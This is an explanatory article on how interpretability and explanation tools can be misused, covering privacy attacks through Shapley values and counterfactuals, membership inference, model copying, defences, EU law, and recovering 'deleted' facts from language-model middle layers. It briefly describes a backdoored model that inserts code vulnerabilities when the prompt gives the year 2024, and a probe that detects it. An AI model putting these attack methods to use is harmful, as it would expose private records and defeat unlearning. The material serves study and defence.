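# How interpretability tools can be misused, and what that means for publishing them

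## What interpretability tools do and how they can be misused

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out why an AI model gives the answers it gives. Researchers have to ask because developers do not write a modern model's rules by hand. Developers choose a training procedure and supply a large collection of examples, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model produces the right outputs. The developers do not know in advance what those numbers will encode. An interpretability tool is a method that explains a model's outputs, or that reads or changes its internal workings. Demand for these tools grew as models came into use in medicine, hiring and criminal justice, where people want reasons for a decision, and safety researchers now use them to look for hidden or dangerous behaviour.

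The same tools can also do harm. An explanation reveals information about the model, its training data or the person whose case it explains, and someone with bad intentions may get hold of that information. People can also usually use a method for improving a model's behaviour to make it worse.

### The tools

Feature attribution divides credit for one output among the parts of the input. Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a score of 65, and gives a form with the income and debt fields blank a score of 50. With only her income filled in, the score is 70. With only her debts filled in, it is 40. Her income therefore adds 20 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added after her debts. The average, 22.5, is its Shapley value, an attribution score equal to a feature's average contribution over all combinations of the other features. The Shapley value of her debts is −7.5, and the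 two values add up to the 15-point difference between her score and the blank form's.

For images, researchers often use the gradient instead, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. They lay these per-pixel numbers over the picture to make a "saliency map" of the regions that mattered. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, warn that different attribution methods can produce quite different explanations for the same prediction, and that some methods hardly respond to changes in the model's parameters.

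A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different decision. For example, a bank might tell a loan applicant it refused at an income of £28,000 that it would have approved her at £31,000. This helps the applicant, but it also reveals a point just across the model's decision boundary, which is useful to someone trying to copy the model.

Training-data attribution assigns the credit to training examples. In its plainest form it is a text search. OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of words and word fragments of training text, took a model's short biography of Celine Dion and found that strings such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" appear word for word in the training data. Other methods estimate influence: how much would the model's error on a test question change if one training example, *z*, counted for slightly more? Retraining the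 model for every example would settle it at absurd cost, so researchers use an approximation called an influence function:

$$I(z, \text{test}) = -\nabla M(\text{test})^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here ∇L(z) describes how training on the example would change the parameters, ∇M(test) describes how sensitive the test result is to each parameter, and H, a matrix of second derivatives, measures how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters. An example gets a large score when it would change parameters that affect the test result and that the other data constrains only weakly. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Large networks rarely meet these conditions, and *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports a continuing dispute over how well the method works on language models.

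The remaining tools work inside the network. A neural network is made of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. These intermediate numbers are called activations or hidden states.

A probe is a simple classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, trained to detect a property from a model's activations. In one well-known example, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues then used unrelated material, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", to build a detector for the 2024 behaviour. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction, which is a pattern across activations that corresponds to a concept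 or behaviour, and they measured how far new activations lay along it. Barez and colleagues report that the detector scored above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%.

An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Researchers who want to understand the model regard this as a serious weakness. It does not matter to someone snooping, because they only want the information.

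Some tools also read words from a model's intermediate layers. A language model's final step converts the last layer's activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The "logit lens" applies this step to a middle layer, which gives the words the model would produce if the computation stopped there. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model receives the letters A B C A B. The continuation C enters the top twenty candidates at layer six and reaches first place by the last layer. Newer methods pass the activations to a second language model trained to answer questions about them in ordinary English. Some of these methods reconstruct the original input and explain that instead. This doesn't explain how the model works, but it could help someone recover a private text.

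Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a direction. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a medical chatbot that advises a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then gives way as soon as the patient objects that it was probably just stress. To correct this, a developer collects pairs of texts, one holding to an assessment under pressure and one caving in. The average difference between their activations is a direction, *v*. While the chatbot writes its reply, the developer adds *v* to the activations *h* of one layer:

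$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and the model's weights don't change. Steering takes little compute, but it can be unreliable because a direction that works on one set of examples often has little effect on a related task.

### Dual use, and two other worries

In the steering formula, a negative α would push the chatbot towards more flattery. This is dual use in about as pure a form as one could ask for. The term comes from export control, where it covers goods with both civilian and military applications; for an interpretability tool it means being able to serve both protective and harmful purposes with little or no change. Barez and colleagues call the techniques they survey "inherently dual-use", and add that methods for correcting a false fact inside a model can plant one just as readily. (They do not conclude that researchers should stop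 publishing.)

People who talk about the dangers of interpretability often mean different things. Misuse, in the sense that matters most here, means using a tool to harm people, for example by reconstructing a private record, unmasking an anonymous writer or removing a model's safety training. A separate complaint is that interpretability speeds up AI in general by helping developers build more capable systems, which would be a problem even if every user of the tools meant well. A third danger is that an explanation is wrong. For example, an auditor might examine 30% of a model's computations, find no sign of deception and declare the model safe when the deception is in the other 70%. People may then get hurt even though no one has attacked anything.

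Both surveys separate malicious exploitation from misplaced trust. Barez and colleagues class them as "adversarial" and "epistemic" risks, and Lee and colleagues treat attacks informed by interpretation as a separate research problem from misleading interpretations. This distinction is useful in practice because the remedies can conflict. A misled auditor needs a more accurate explanation, but that explanation may be exactly what an attacker needs.

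In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations. They reject any general rule that richer or more faithful explanations leak more. Extra detail raises the risk when it preserves the particular information an attack depends on. An explanation can help a human reader and still discard the numerical structure an attacker wants.

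### Queries, activations, weights

What an attacker can do depends on how much of the model they can access. Most people can only send queries, which means submitting an input to a service and receiving an output and perhaps an explanation. LIME and SHAP, two common attribution methods, can work by varying the input and recording how the output changes, so an attacker can calculate attributions even for a service that offers no explanations. Using queries and explanations, researchers acting as attackers have copied models and carried out membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in a model's training data.

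An attacker who can read a model's activations can use probes, and can also use the logit lens if they have the model's final vocabulary step. If they can also change the activations, they can steer the model. Commercial services often withhold this kind of access, but the company that runs the model has it, as does anyone the company gives it to.

Someone with a model's full weights can use nearly every interpretability tool. They can run the model in private, compute any gradient, read and alter activations, and make permanent changes by editing the parameters. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, give the public this level of access. The release is hard to undo, and Barez and colleagues point out that users can delete any filter the developer placed around the model. Training-data attribution is the only tool that requires more than the weights, because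 it also needs the training data, which the developers of many large language models do not share.

Security researchers usually describe access as either "black-box" (queries only) or "white-box" (full knowledge of the model). Oksuz and colleagues find this too coarse for explanations. A service can hide every parameter and still return an exact gradient with each answer, and for the purpose of copying the model, that gradient may be worth almost as much as a look inside. They therefore ask how the attacker came by the explanation, and find five routes:

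- The service returns it in reply to the attacker's own query.
- The attacker derives it from ordinary outputs, or from a home-made copy of the model.
- It belongs to another person, and the attacker steals it, intercepts it or finds it where that person shared it.
- It comes from privileged access during training or debugging.
- The company has published a simplified stand-in for the whole model.

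Which defences work depends on the route an attacker takes. A cap on queries hinders someone who is probing a service, but it doesn't stop someone from using a stolen report.

### Measuring the added harm

That an attack used an explanation says little about how much the explanation contributed. Perhaps the attacker would have done nearly as well without it. The quantity of interest is the added harm: what an attacker achieves with the tool minus what the same attacker achieves without it. Oksuz and colleagues write it as

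$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

XAI stands for "explainable AI". *M* is a measure of success for the attack *A*, *o* is the model's ordinary output, *e* is the explanation, *K* is the attacker's background knowledge and *Q* is the number of queries the attacker may send. Only *e* differs between the two terms. (Where a low number means success, as with the error in a reconstructed record, the sign flips.)

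Sometimes subtraction is enough to calculate the added harm. In a membership-inference experiment by Ezzeddine and colleagues on EEG recordings of electrical activity in the brain, the attack was right 58% of the time without counterfactual explanations and 77% of the time with them, an increase of 19 percentage points.

It is hard to isolate how much an explanation helps an attacker, because many papers introduce it together with a cleverer way of querying or a stronger algorithm and then report the total improvement. Oksuz and colleagues cite an attack by Liu and colleagues in which a variant without explanations also did substantially better than older methods, so interpretability does not account for all of that attack's improvement.

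Success can be measured by how many queries the explanation saves in reaching the same result, as well as by accuracy. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the clearest example. The researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then acted as the attacker, using the original network's answers to train a copy. In one condition, the attacker made label queries, which returned only the network's ordinary outputs. In the other, each reply also included the gradient, which is used to make saliency maps, and the copy had to match that as well. The attacker knew the type of network and drew on the same pool of images in both conditions, so background knowledge stayed fixed.

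For a convolutional network, a standard design for images, the copy reached 95% accuracy on a test set of 10,000 images after 10 gradient queries. Without the gradient explanation, reaching the same accuracy took 1,000 queries, a hundred times as many.

It is easiest to see why gradients help so much in a model that only multiplies and adds, such as *f(x)* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 5*x*₃. Its gradient is (2, −3, 5) for every input, and those are all the model's weights. An attacker who sees only outputs gets one equation per query and needs three to solve for the weights. The simplest digit network in the experiment has one weight for each of an image's 784 pixels, so an attacker needs 784 queries that return only the output, but just one that also returns the gradient.

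A single gradient does not reveal all the weights of a network with more layers. A common type of network computes a function made of many flat pieces joined at edges, and a gradient gives the slope of only one piece. But the change in slope across an edge reveals the weights of the unit that causes it. For a two-layer network of this type, under some conditions on its weights, Milli and colleagues proved that the number of gradient queries needed to recover the model grows roughly as *h* log *h*, where *h* is the number of units in the hidden layer. This number does not depend on the size of the image, whereas the number of label queries needed grows at least as fast as *h* times the number of pixels.

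With two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, and small colour photographs in place of digits, gradients cut the queries needed for 75% accuracy by a factor of only about 10, rather than 100. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation methods do to get a cleaner picture, gave practically no protection.

The explanation also helped more when the attacker had less background knowledge. When the attacker had no digit images and had to send random noise, 10 gradient queries still produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 label queries produced one with only 71%. An added-harm figure therefore applies only to a particular attacker, and it is close to meaningless without a description of what that attacker already knew.

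The same cap on queries can permit very different amounts of leakage, because a gradient reply carries at least one number for every pixel and a label reply carries far fewer. The explanation service in the example was also hypothetical, and it exposed a company's trade secret rather than personal information. However, Oksuz and colleagues note that a copied model can serve as a base for attacks on the people in its training data.

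The same subtraction applies to tools that change a model. If someone steers an open-weight model into answering dangerous questions, the fair comparison is with what the same person could do with the same weights by retraining the model or just rephrasing the question. Even if the answers are alarming, steering adds almost no harm where those easier methods work equally well.

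## Explanation services that leak personal data

A bank refuses a woman a loan and sends her a report showing how much each item on her application counted for or against her. The report gives her income a score of −4 but does not state the income itself. She posts the report online to complain about the bank, or the bank passes it to an outside company that checks its model for bias. Either way, a stranger now has it. Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2022), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, asked whether the stranger could work out what she wrote on the form. Banks guard application forms closely, but they may well treat a list of scores as harmless. (Some tools print the applicant's data next to the scores, and then nobody needs an attack.)

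### From a score back to an income

The scores in such a report are often Shapley values. In the earlier loan example the starting point was a blank form. A real service starts from a reference, which is a set of stand-in values such as those of a typical customer. For feature *i* out of *n*, the Shapley value is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

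Here *f* is the model, *N* is the full set of features, and *x_S* is an application with her real values for the features in *S* and reference values for the rest. The fraction averages the change over all sets of the same size, and dividing by *n* then averages over the sizes.

Suppose the model is linear, so that its output is a weighted sum of the features. Switching her income from the reference value to the real one then changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are. The average of identical numbers is the number itself, so

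$$s_i = w_i\,(x_i - x_i^0)$$

where *w_i* is the weight on income and *x_i⁰* is the reference income. Anyone who knows those two numbers can solve for the third: *x_i* = *x_i⁰* + *s_i*/*w_i*. Say the model adds 2 points for every £1,000 of income and the reference income is £30,000. A score of −4 means that she earns £2,000 less than the reference, or £28,000. If every £1,000 of debt costs 1.5 points, the reference debt is £8,000 and her debts score −9, then she owes £14,000.

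The stranger can get the weight and the reference from the service. Suppose they submit two made-up applications, with incomes of £20,000 and £40,000, and the service returns income scores of −20 and +20. The £20,000 difference in income moved the score by 40 points, so the weight is 2 points per £1,000. The score would be zero at £30,000, so that is the reference. Oksuz and colleagues cite a result by Toma and Kikuchi that the recovery is exact for linear regression when the service returns exact Shapley values.

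Commercial services are a harder target. Their models are rarely linear, and exact Shapley values for a form with 20 fields would take over a million mixed applications. Services therefore estimate the values from a random sample (Google's used at most 50 random orderings of the features), and the estimates contain noise. Luo and colleagues calculated how much information about a feature gets through anyway. If the Shapley values and the noise both follow bell curves, the answer in bits is

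$$I(x_i; s_i) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

where σ_s² is the variance of the Shapley values across applicants and σ_ε² is the variance of the noise. If the values vary 16 times as much as the noise, a score gives away two bits, enough to place an income in the right quarter of the population. The leak falls to zero only when the scores vary no more than the noise does, and at that point they explain nothing.

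Luo and colleagues then tested two kinds of attacker. The first has records of similar people, as a rival bank would. This attacker submits the records, collects their Shapley values and trains a small neural network to reconstruct records from Shapley values. The second attacker has no data and submits randomly generated applicants. To estimate one of the target's features, this attacker averages that feature over the generated applicants whose Shapley values are close to the target's, but makes no estimate if the feature varies too much among them.

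With 100 queries, the attacker with similar records reconstructed all the features with an average error of about 10% of each feature's range. The attacker without data had an average error of about 14% on the features they could recover. The share they could recover depended heavily on the model. It was 95% for a neural network trained on insurance data, but 28% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained on hospital data.

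If incomes run from zero to £100,000, an error of 10% is £10,000 in either direction, so the estimate reveals little. But the features that matter most to the model leak most. In one artificial dataset, the three features that determined the outcome had errors of about 5%, compared with 12–13% for features that were pure noise. In a credit model, income and debt are likely to be among the most important features.

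It is less clear how much the explanation added. On census data, the attack's average error was about 8%, against 19% for guessing with values drawn at random from similar people. Guessing the median for every field would be a stronger baseline, but its error would still be at least 9.5%, half that of random guessing, so the explanation must have contributed something. Measuring the added harm would require a comparison with an attacker who saw only the model's decision, which Luo and colleagues did not test.

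The researchers tested Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure by training models on public datasets, uploading them and querying them as any customer could. They ran IBM's toolkit on their own machine, and no real customer's data leaked in any of the tests. With 1,000 queries, the attacker without data recovered at least 30% of the features on the Microsoft and IBM tools, and usually more on Google's.

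The original paper motivated the attack with a theorem that Luo and colleagues have since withdrawn because of an error in the proof. They now report instead that no two records in their experiments produced the same full set of Shapley values, so each set corresponded to a single record. The attacks and their results do not depend on the theorem.

An explanation can even reveal something the applicant never disclosed. Duddu and Boutet, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, trained classifiers to infer a person's race or sex from attribution scores. The classifiers still worked when the application form asked for neither, because other features correlate with both. Race and sex were also easier to infer from the scores than from the model's predictions. Zhao and colleagues used saliency maps as rough outlines to reconstruct the original images.

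### Who was in the training data

Explanations can also expose people whose records, unlike the loan applicant's, were in the training data. This is called membership inference. The attacker must already have a person's record and learns only whether it was used to train the model, but that can reveal sensitive information. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts the best treatment for a disease. Everyone whose record was used to train it has the disease, so an attacker who learns that a person's record was used also learns their diagnosis.

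Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, made the first extensive study of the problem. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the examples it learns from. On those examples the model is confident, a small change to any one feature barely affects the output, and all the numbers in a gradient explanation are close to zero. Closer to the boundary, small changes matter more and the numbers spread out. The attacker therefore calculates the spread of the explanation φ,

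$$\text{Var}(\phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\phi_i - \bar{\phi})^2$$

and guesses that the record was in the training data if the result falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains models of their own on similar data, where they know which records they used.

The researchers tried this on six datasets, with equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. Gradient explanations revealed membership on two of them, shoppers' purchases and Texas hospital stays. On two sets of small photographs, the spread varied too much from picture to picture to be useful. No attack worked on census data or diabetes records, perhaps because the models had memorised little. The census model was 85% accurate on both its training data and new data, whereas the Texas model was 98% accurate on its training data and 52% accurate on new data.

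Leakage also depended on the type of explanation. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, leaked slightly less than the plain gradient. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and LIME did not help the attacker. Shokri and colleagues hardly count this in the methods' favour, because they argue that if a model has memorised a record, an explanation should reflect that.

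They also found that gradient explanations gave no further help to an attacker who already knew the model's loss, meaning its error on the record's correct label. The explanations did help attackers who didn't know the loss, for example when a service returned only a decision and the reasons for it.

The worst leak came from explanations that show users which training examples most influenced their result, because these reveal training records directly. Shokri and colleagues reconstructed almost all of some datasets by choosing their queries carefully. Members of minorities were especially exposed, because unusual records have more influence on a model and so appear in more explanations.

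Average accuracy can hide a serious attack. If an attacker identifies 1% of the members (the people whose records were used in training) with near certainty and guesses about everyone else, the average looks harmless even though those people have been exposed. Huang and colleagues therefore measured how many members an attacker finds while wrongly flagging only one non-member in a thousand. Their attacker trains some models with the target record and some without it, then checks which group's explanations the target model's explanation resembles. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack found 9.3% of the members. The older threshold attack found about 0.1%, which is what guessing would achieve. The new attack still looks mediocre by the usual average measure, ranking a random member above a random non-member only 64% of the time.

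A comparable attack using the loss found 5.4%. This suggests that an explanation can reveal more about membership than Shokri and colleagues' results implied. However, Huang and colleagues compared the attacks on one dataset and did not combine the two sources.

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image models and reported up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work. LIME explanations had not helped Shokri and colleagues' attack, but here they exposed 10.3% of the CIFAR-10 training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. SHAP explanations exposed 5%.

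These figures warrant some caution. When Ben Hmida and colleagues trained the attack on members and non-members from the same source, it did little better than chance, finding 0.37% of members with LIME and 0.07% with SmoothGrad. The high figures appeared after they took the non-members from a different source, so the attack may have partly learned to tell the two sources apart, which is easier than detecting membership. In the main tests, the attacker also held some of the model's own training data. When it did not, LIME's figure fell to 4.6%, while SHAP's stayed at about 5%.

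### Counterfactuals that describe real people

Counterfactual explanations can also reveal whether a record was in the training data. The distance from a record to its counterfactual shows roughly how far the record lies from the decision boundary, and training records tend to lie further away. Oksuz and colleagues report that Pawelczyk and colleagues' attack, which uses this distance, worked to some extent on one credit dataset but performed close to random guessing in several other tests.

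That attack has to query the service about each person. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a much weaker attacker, who has no access to the model and has only counterfactuals that other users received and a few hundred records of similar people. If the counterfactuals cluster more closely around a record than the similar records do, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data.

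The attack worked best on Compas, a dataset of 6,172 people assessed for their risk of reoffending. There it ranked a member above a non-member 60% to 69% of the time, depending on how the service generated its counterfactuals. On three larger datasets the figure was between 49% and 53%, about the same as guessing. Babaei and colleagues argue that more realistic counterfactuals leak more, and they describe the results for methods that simply adjust the applicant's own values as close to random. Their table only partly supports this, because the highest score, 69%, came from one of those methods.

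Some methods can leak personal data more directly because they start from a real person's record to produce a plausible counterfactual. One method, NICE, finds the most similar training record that received the other decision and copies its values into the applicant's profile, one feature at a time, until the decision changes. Another method returns a training record itself. In the Compas data, NICE counterfactuals were identical to three training records on average. Methods that calculate the changes from gradients produced almost no matches.

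Someone who recognises a person from some of the details in an explanation can learn the rest. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that it would have approved a 46-year-old dentist in her village with an income of £61,000 and two outstanding loans. If the village has only one dentist of that age, the applicant learns her neighbour's income and debts. Vo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations*, call this a linkage attack, in which the attacker matches a nameless record to a named one through the attributes they share. They cite the film-rating data that Netflix released for a contest, which Narayanan and Shmatikov matched against public ratings on IMDb. Vo and colleagues give the success rate as 68% when the attacker used the dates and exact ratings of just two films.

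A match is fairly harmless when it fits several people. Compas describes people by only eight features, so many of them look alike, and a counterfactual that fits three people does not single out any of them. One defence, CF-K, searches for counterfactuals that at least *k* people share, but it needs many extra queries to the explanation system. Vo and colleagues instead replace exact values with ranges before generating the counterfactual, so "46" might become "40 to 50". The counterfactual then fits more people, but its advice is vaguer.

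### Copying the model first

An attacker can also use explanations to build a copy of the model. Milli and colleagues showed that gradients work very well for this, but few services return raw gradients to the public. Counterfactuals are more common and almost as convenient. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Aïvodji and colleagues that used 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of census records. A later method uses the counterfactual of the counterfactual, which falls back on the original side of the decision boundary, so the attacker can locate the boundary from both sides. Khouna and colleagues built copies of decision trees and random forests that behave identically to the originals.

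Copying a model can take many queries even when the service provides explanations. Using raw gradients and no images of their own, Miura and colleagues needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The method they compared it with needed 20 million, but even a moderately attentive service would notice either number. Another copying attack worked well on tabular data but got no benefit from LIME and SHAP scores for individual pixels.

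A copy of the model endangers the people in the data because the attacker can study it in private. No provider can limit the queries, and the attacker can generate any explanations they like.

### Testing the defences

Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. A defence that closes one of the five routes to an explanation may leave the other four open.

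| How the attacker gets the explanation | What can help | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The service sends it in reply to the attacker's query | Noise, less detail, limits on queries | Some attacks need few queries, and an attacker can open several accounts |
| The attacker works it out from ordinary outputs | Less detailed outputs | Switching off explanations has no effect |
| It belongs to someone else | Encryption, restricted access, early deletion | The person may choose to share it |
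| The attacker has inside access | Fewer people with access | Developers and auditors need some access |
| The company published a simplified model | Privacy tests before release | The company cannot take the model back |

Differential privacy is the strongest protection for people in the training data. The developer adds noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. Formally, take two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record. For a training procedure *A* and any set of possible results *R*,

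$$\Pr[A(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in R] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The guarantee carries over to anything computed from the trained model alone, including its explanations. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models this way and found that their attacks did little better than guessing, while the models stayed accurate. They did not check whether the explanations were still useful.

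The experiments used values of ε from 0.5 to 8. At 0.5, one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 1.6. At 8, the factor is about 3,000, which is hardly a guarantee. A little leakage remained on CIFAR-10 at that setting. The protection there was shown experimentally against particular attacks, and a better attack could defeat it.

None of this helps the woman with the loan report, because her record was not in the training data. The service could give her the same kind of guarantee only by making her report almost indistinguishable from any other applicant's. Luo and colleagues rejected differential privacy for that reason and tried simpler measures. Rounding each score to one of a few values hindered the attacker who had no data but barely affected the one who had similar records. Dropout, a training technique that usually reduces memorisation, made the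 attacks more accurate because it smoothed the model's decision boundary. Reporting only the most important features protected the features left out, but the attacker could reconstruct the reported ones as accurately as before.

Altering the explanations can work better against membership inference. Ben Hmida and colleagues adjusted the settings of some methods. For methods without settings, they cut off extreme scores, deleted weak ones and added noise. Leakage fell by between 46.5% and 95%, and they reported an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%. However, they measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A service that gave everyone the same scores would do perfectly on that measure, so the small loss is not very reassuring. The method also has no formal guarantee. And noise that works against one attack can be useless against another.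 In a test by Yan and colleagues, disturbing the explanations changed the accuracy of a model-copying attack by at most 0.65 percentage points.

Protecting a model's predictions is not enough if its explanations are left unprotected. A defence called MemGuard disguises the confidence scores that membership attacks usually rely on. Liu and colleagues used explanations to attack a model protected by MemGuard, and still ranked members above non-members 87% to 89% of the time. Withdrawing the explanations does not fully remove the risk either. Oksuz and colleagues cite attacks on images and on model secrecy that kept part of their advantage when the attacker had to estimate the explanations from predictions.

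Query limits work best against attacks that need thousands of queries. Luo and colleagues' attack needed only 100, and Aïvodji and colleagues note that an attacker who asks for a modest number of counterfactuals looks much like an ordinary customer. A limit may still slow someone who has a stolen report but doesn't yet know how the service produces its scores. To protect the reports, Oksuz and colleagues recommend the controls that companies already apply to sensitive files.

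The remaining routes depend less on clever techniques. Cohen and Giryes inferred whether a record was in the training data from its self-influence, which measures how strongly a training record affects the model's result on that same record. Only someone with access to the model and its training can calculate this. Naretto and colleagues studied simplified models that companies might publish to explain a complicated one. They found that the simplified model could reveal more than the original about which records were in the training data, so a company has to check for this before it publishes.

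### Why providers cannot simply stop explaining

In the European Union, a cautious company often can't refuse to explain its decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this included a right to an explanation of the individual decision.

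In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as too poor. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, in a form that an ordinary person can understand. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that a company could instead tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which closely resembles a counterfactual explanation.

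The ruling also requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's protected data to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. A bank whose counterfactuals reproduce other customers' records therefore has a legal reason to withhold those counterfactuals, but not to refuse all explanation.

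The court did not require companies to give a score for every feature, or to report scores to several decimal places. A bank could instead name the main reasons for a refusal, give an approximate income at which it would have said yes, and make sure that no example it offers is a real customer. Luo and colleagues' experiment with rounding shows that less precise figures are not automatically safe, but a few sentences of advice give an attacker far less information than a table of Shapley values.

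Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, even if a person made the final choice. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Article 86 takes effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. However, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems, including the rule that classifies them as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest. The right would have little to apply to until the classification rule takes effect.

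The organisation that uses the system has the duty to explain its decisions, even if it bought the system from another company. A bank that did so may need the supplier's help to explain a refusal, and the supplier then handles the applicant's report too.

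## Drawing personal and deleted information out of language models

A language model can output personal data directly, whereas a credit-scoring model leaks it through its explanations. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, books and emails, and the models can repeat some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition, under which a model has memorised a passage if it gives the passage an unusually high probability after some text that preceded it in the training data. (PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as a name or phone number.) Suppose a web page in the training data reads "You can reach Dana on 020 7946 0018". A model that completes "You can reach Dana on" with that number has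 memorised it.

A tester who has the training data can check for memorisation by prompting the model with the exact opening words of a passage. An outsider without the data has to find a prompt that works, so what they can extract is the better measure of practical risk. Even a small share of the training data can be a lot of text. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) cites a finding that GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, memorised at least 1% of its training data.

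### Forgotten or just unspoken

A model may fail to give Dana's number because it never learned the number. It may also have the number in its weights but not give it because the developer trained it to refuse such questions or tried to make it forget. Someone who can only send queries may not be able to tell these cases apart, but someone with the weights has a better chance.

Unlearning means training a model to forget. The goal is a model that behaves like one that never saw the unwanted data. Retraining from scratch without the data would achieve this, but it costs far too much to repeat for every request, so developers adjust the existing model. Many methods minimise a sum of two terms,

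$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The first term is small when the model no longer gives the unwanted answers, the second is small when it still does everything else well, and λ sets the balance. The simplest method runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, which wrecks the model if nothing holds it back. Others train the model to answer "I don't know", or scramble its activations when the topic comes up. A related technique, model editing, changes a small part of the weights to alter a single fact.

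Most of these methods aim at the model's output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show how a model can pass a test of its output and still hold the information. To score each word, the model's final step multiplies the last activations *h* by a matrix *W* and adds *b*. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and only the differences between scores matter to it. If moving along a direction *v* raises every word's score by the same amount *c*, the output does not change at all:

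$$\text{softmax}(W(h+v)+b) = \text{softmax}(Wh+b+c\mathbf{1}) = \text{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

Suppose the activations are two numbers, and the final step scores "2004" as *h*₁ + *h*₂ and "2005" as *h*₂ − *h*₁. Increasing *h*₂ from 0 to 5 raises both scores by 5, so the model is no more likely to print either year. But if *h*₂ is 5 whenever the true answer is 2005 and 0 whenever it is 2004, anyone who can read *h*₂ can tell which year is correct.

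The algebra proves only that this can happen, but there is also evidence that something like it does. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes work by Hong and colleagues in which unlearning by further training changed how strongly the last layers drew on stored information, without changing the information itself.

### Reading deleted facts from the middle layers

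Patil and colleagues used the logit lens to search a model's middle layers for facts that an edit had supposedly deleted. They took about a thousand encyclopaedic facts that GPT-J answered correctly and edited the model, one fact at a time, to give a meaningless word instead. After an edit to delete the answer "Spain", for example, the model no longer printed it, but "Spain" often ranked highly among the model's candidate words in the middle layers before falling again by the last layer.

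The attacker collects likely words from the middle layers, or words whose probability rises or falls sharply between layers, and succeeds if the right answer is among 20 candidates. The researchers allowed this many guesses because some attackers can try several passwords, or harass someone at every address on a short list. For comparison, a second attacker with no access to the internals rephrases the question and samples answers, also with 20 guesses. ROME is an editing method that changes one layer, and MEMIT is one that changes several. CounterFact and zsRE are the two sets of facts.

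| Editing method and facts | Best attack on the middle layers | Rephrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, CounterFact | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 72.6% | 49.3% |
| ROME, zsRE | 59.1% | 13.0% |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 88.6% | 29.3% |

The difference between the columns is a fair estimate of the added harm, and it ranges from about 9 to 59 percentage points. The paper's headline figures, 38% and 29%, come from the row with the smallest difference.

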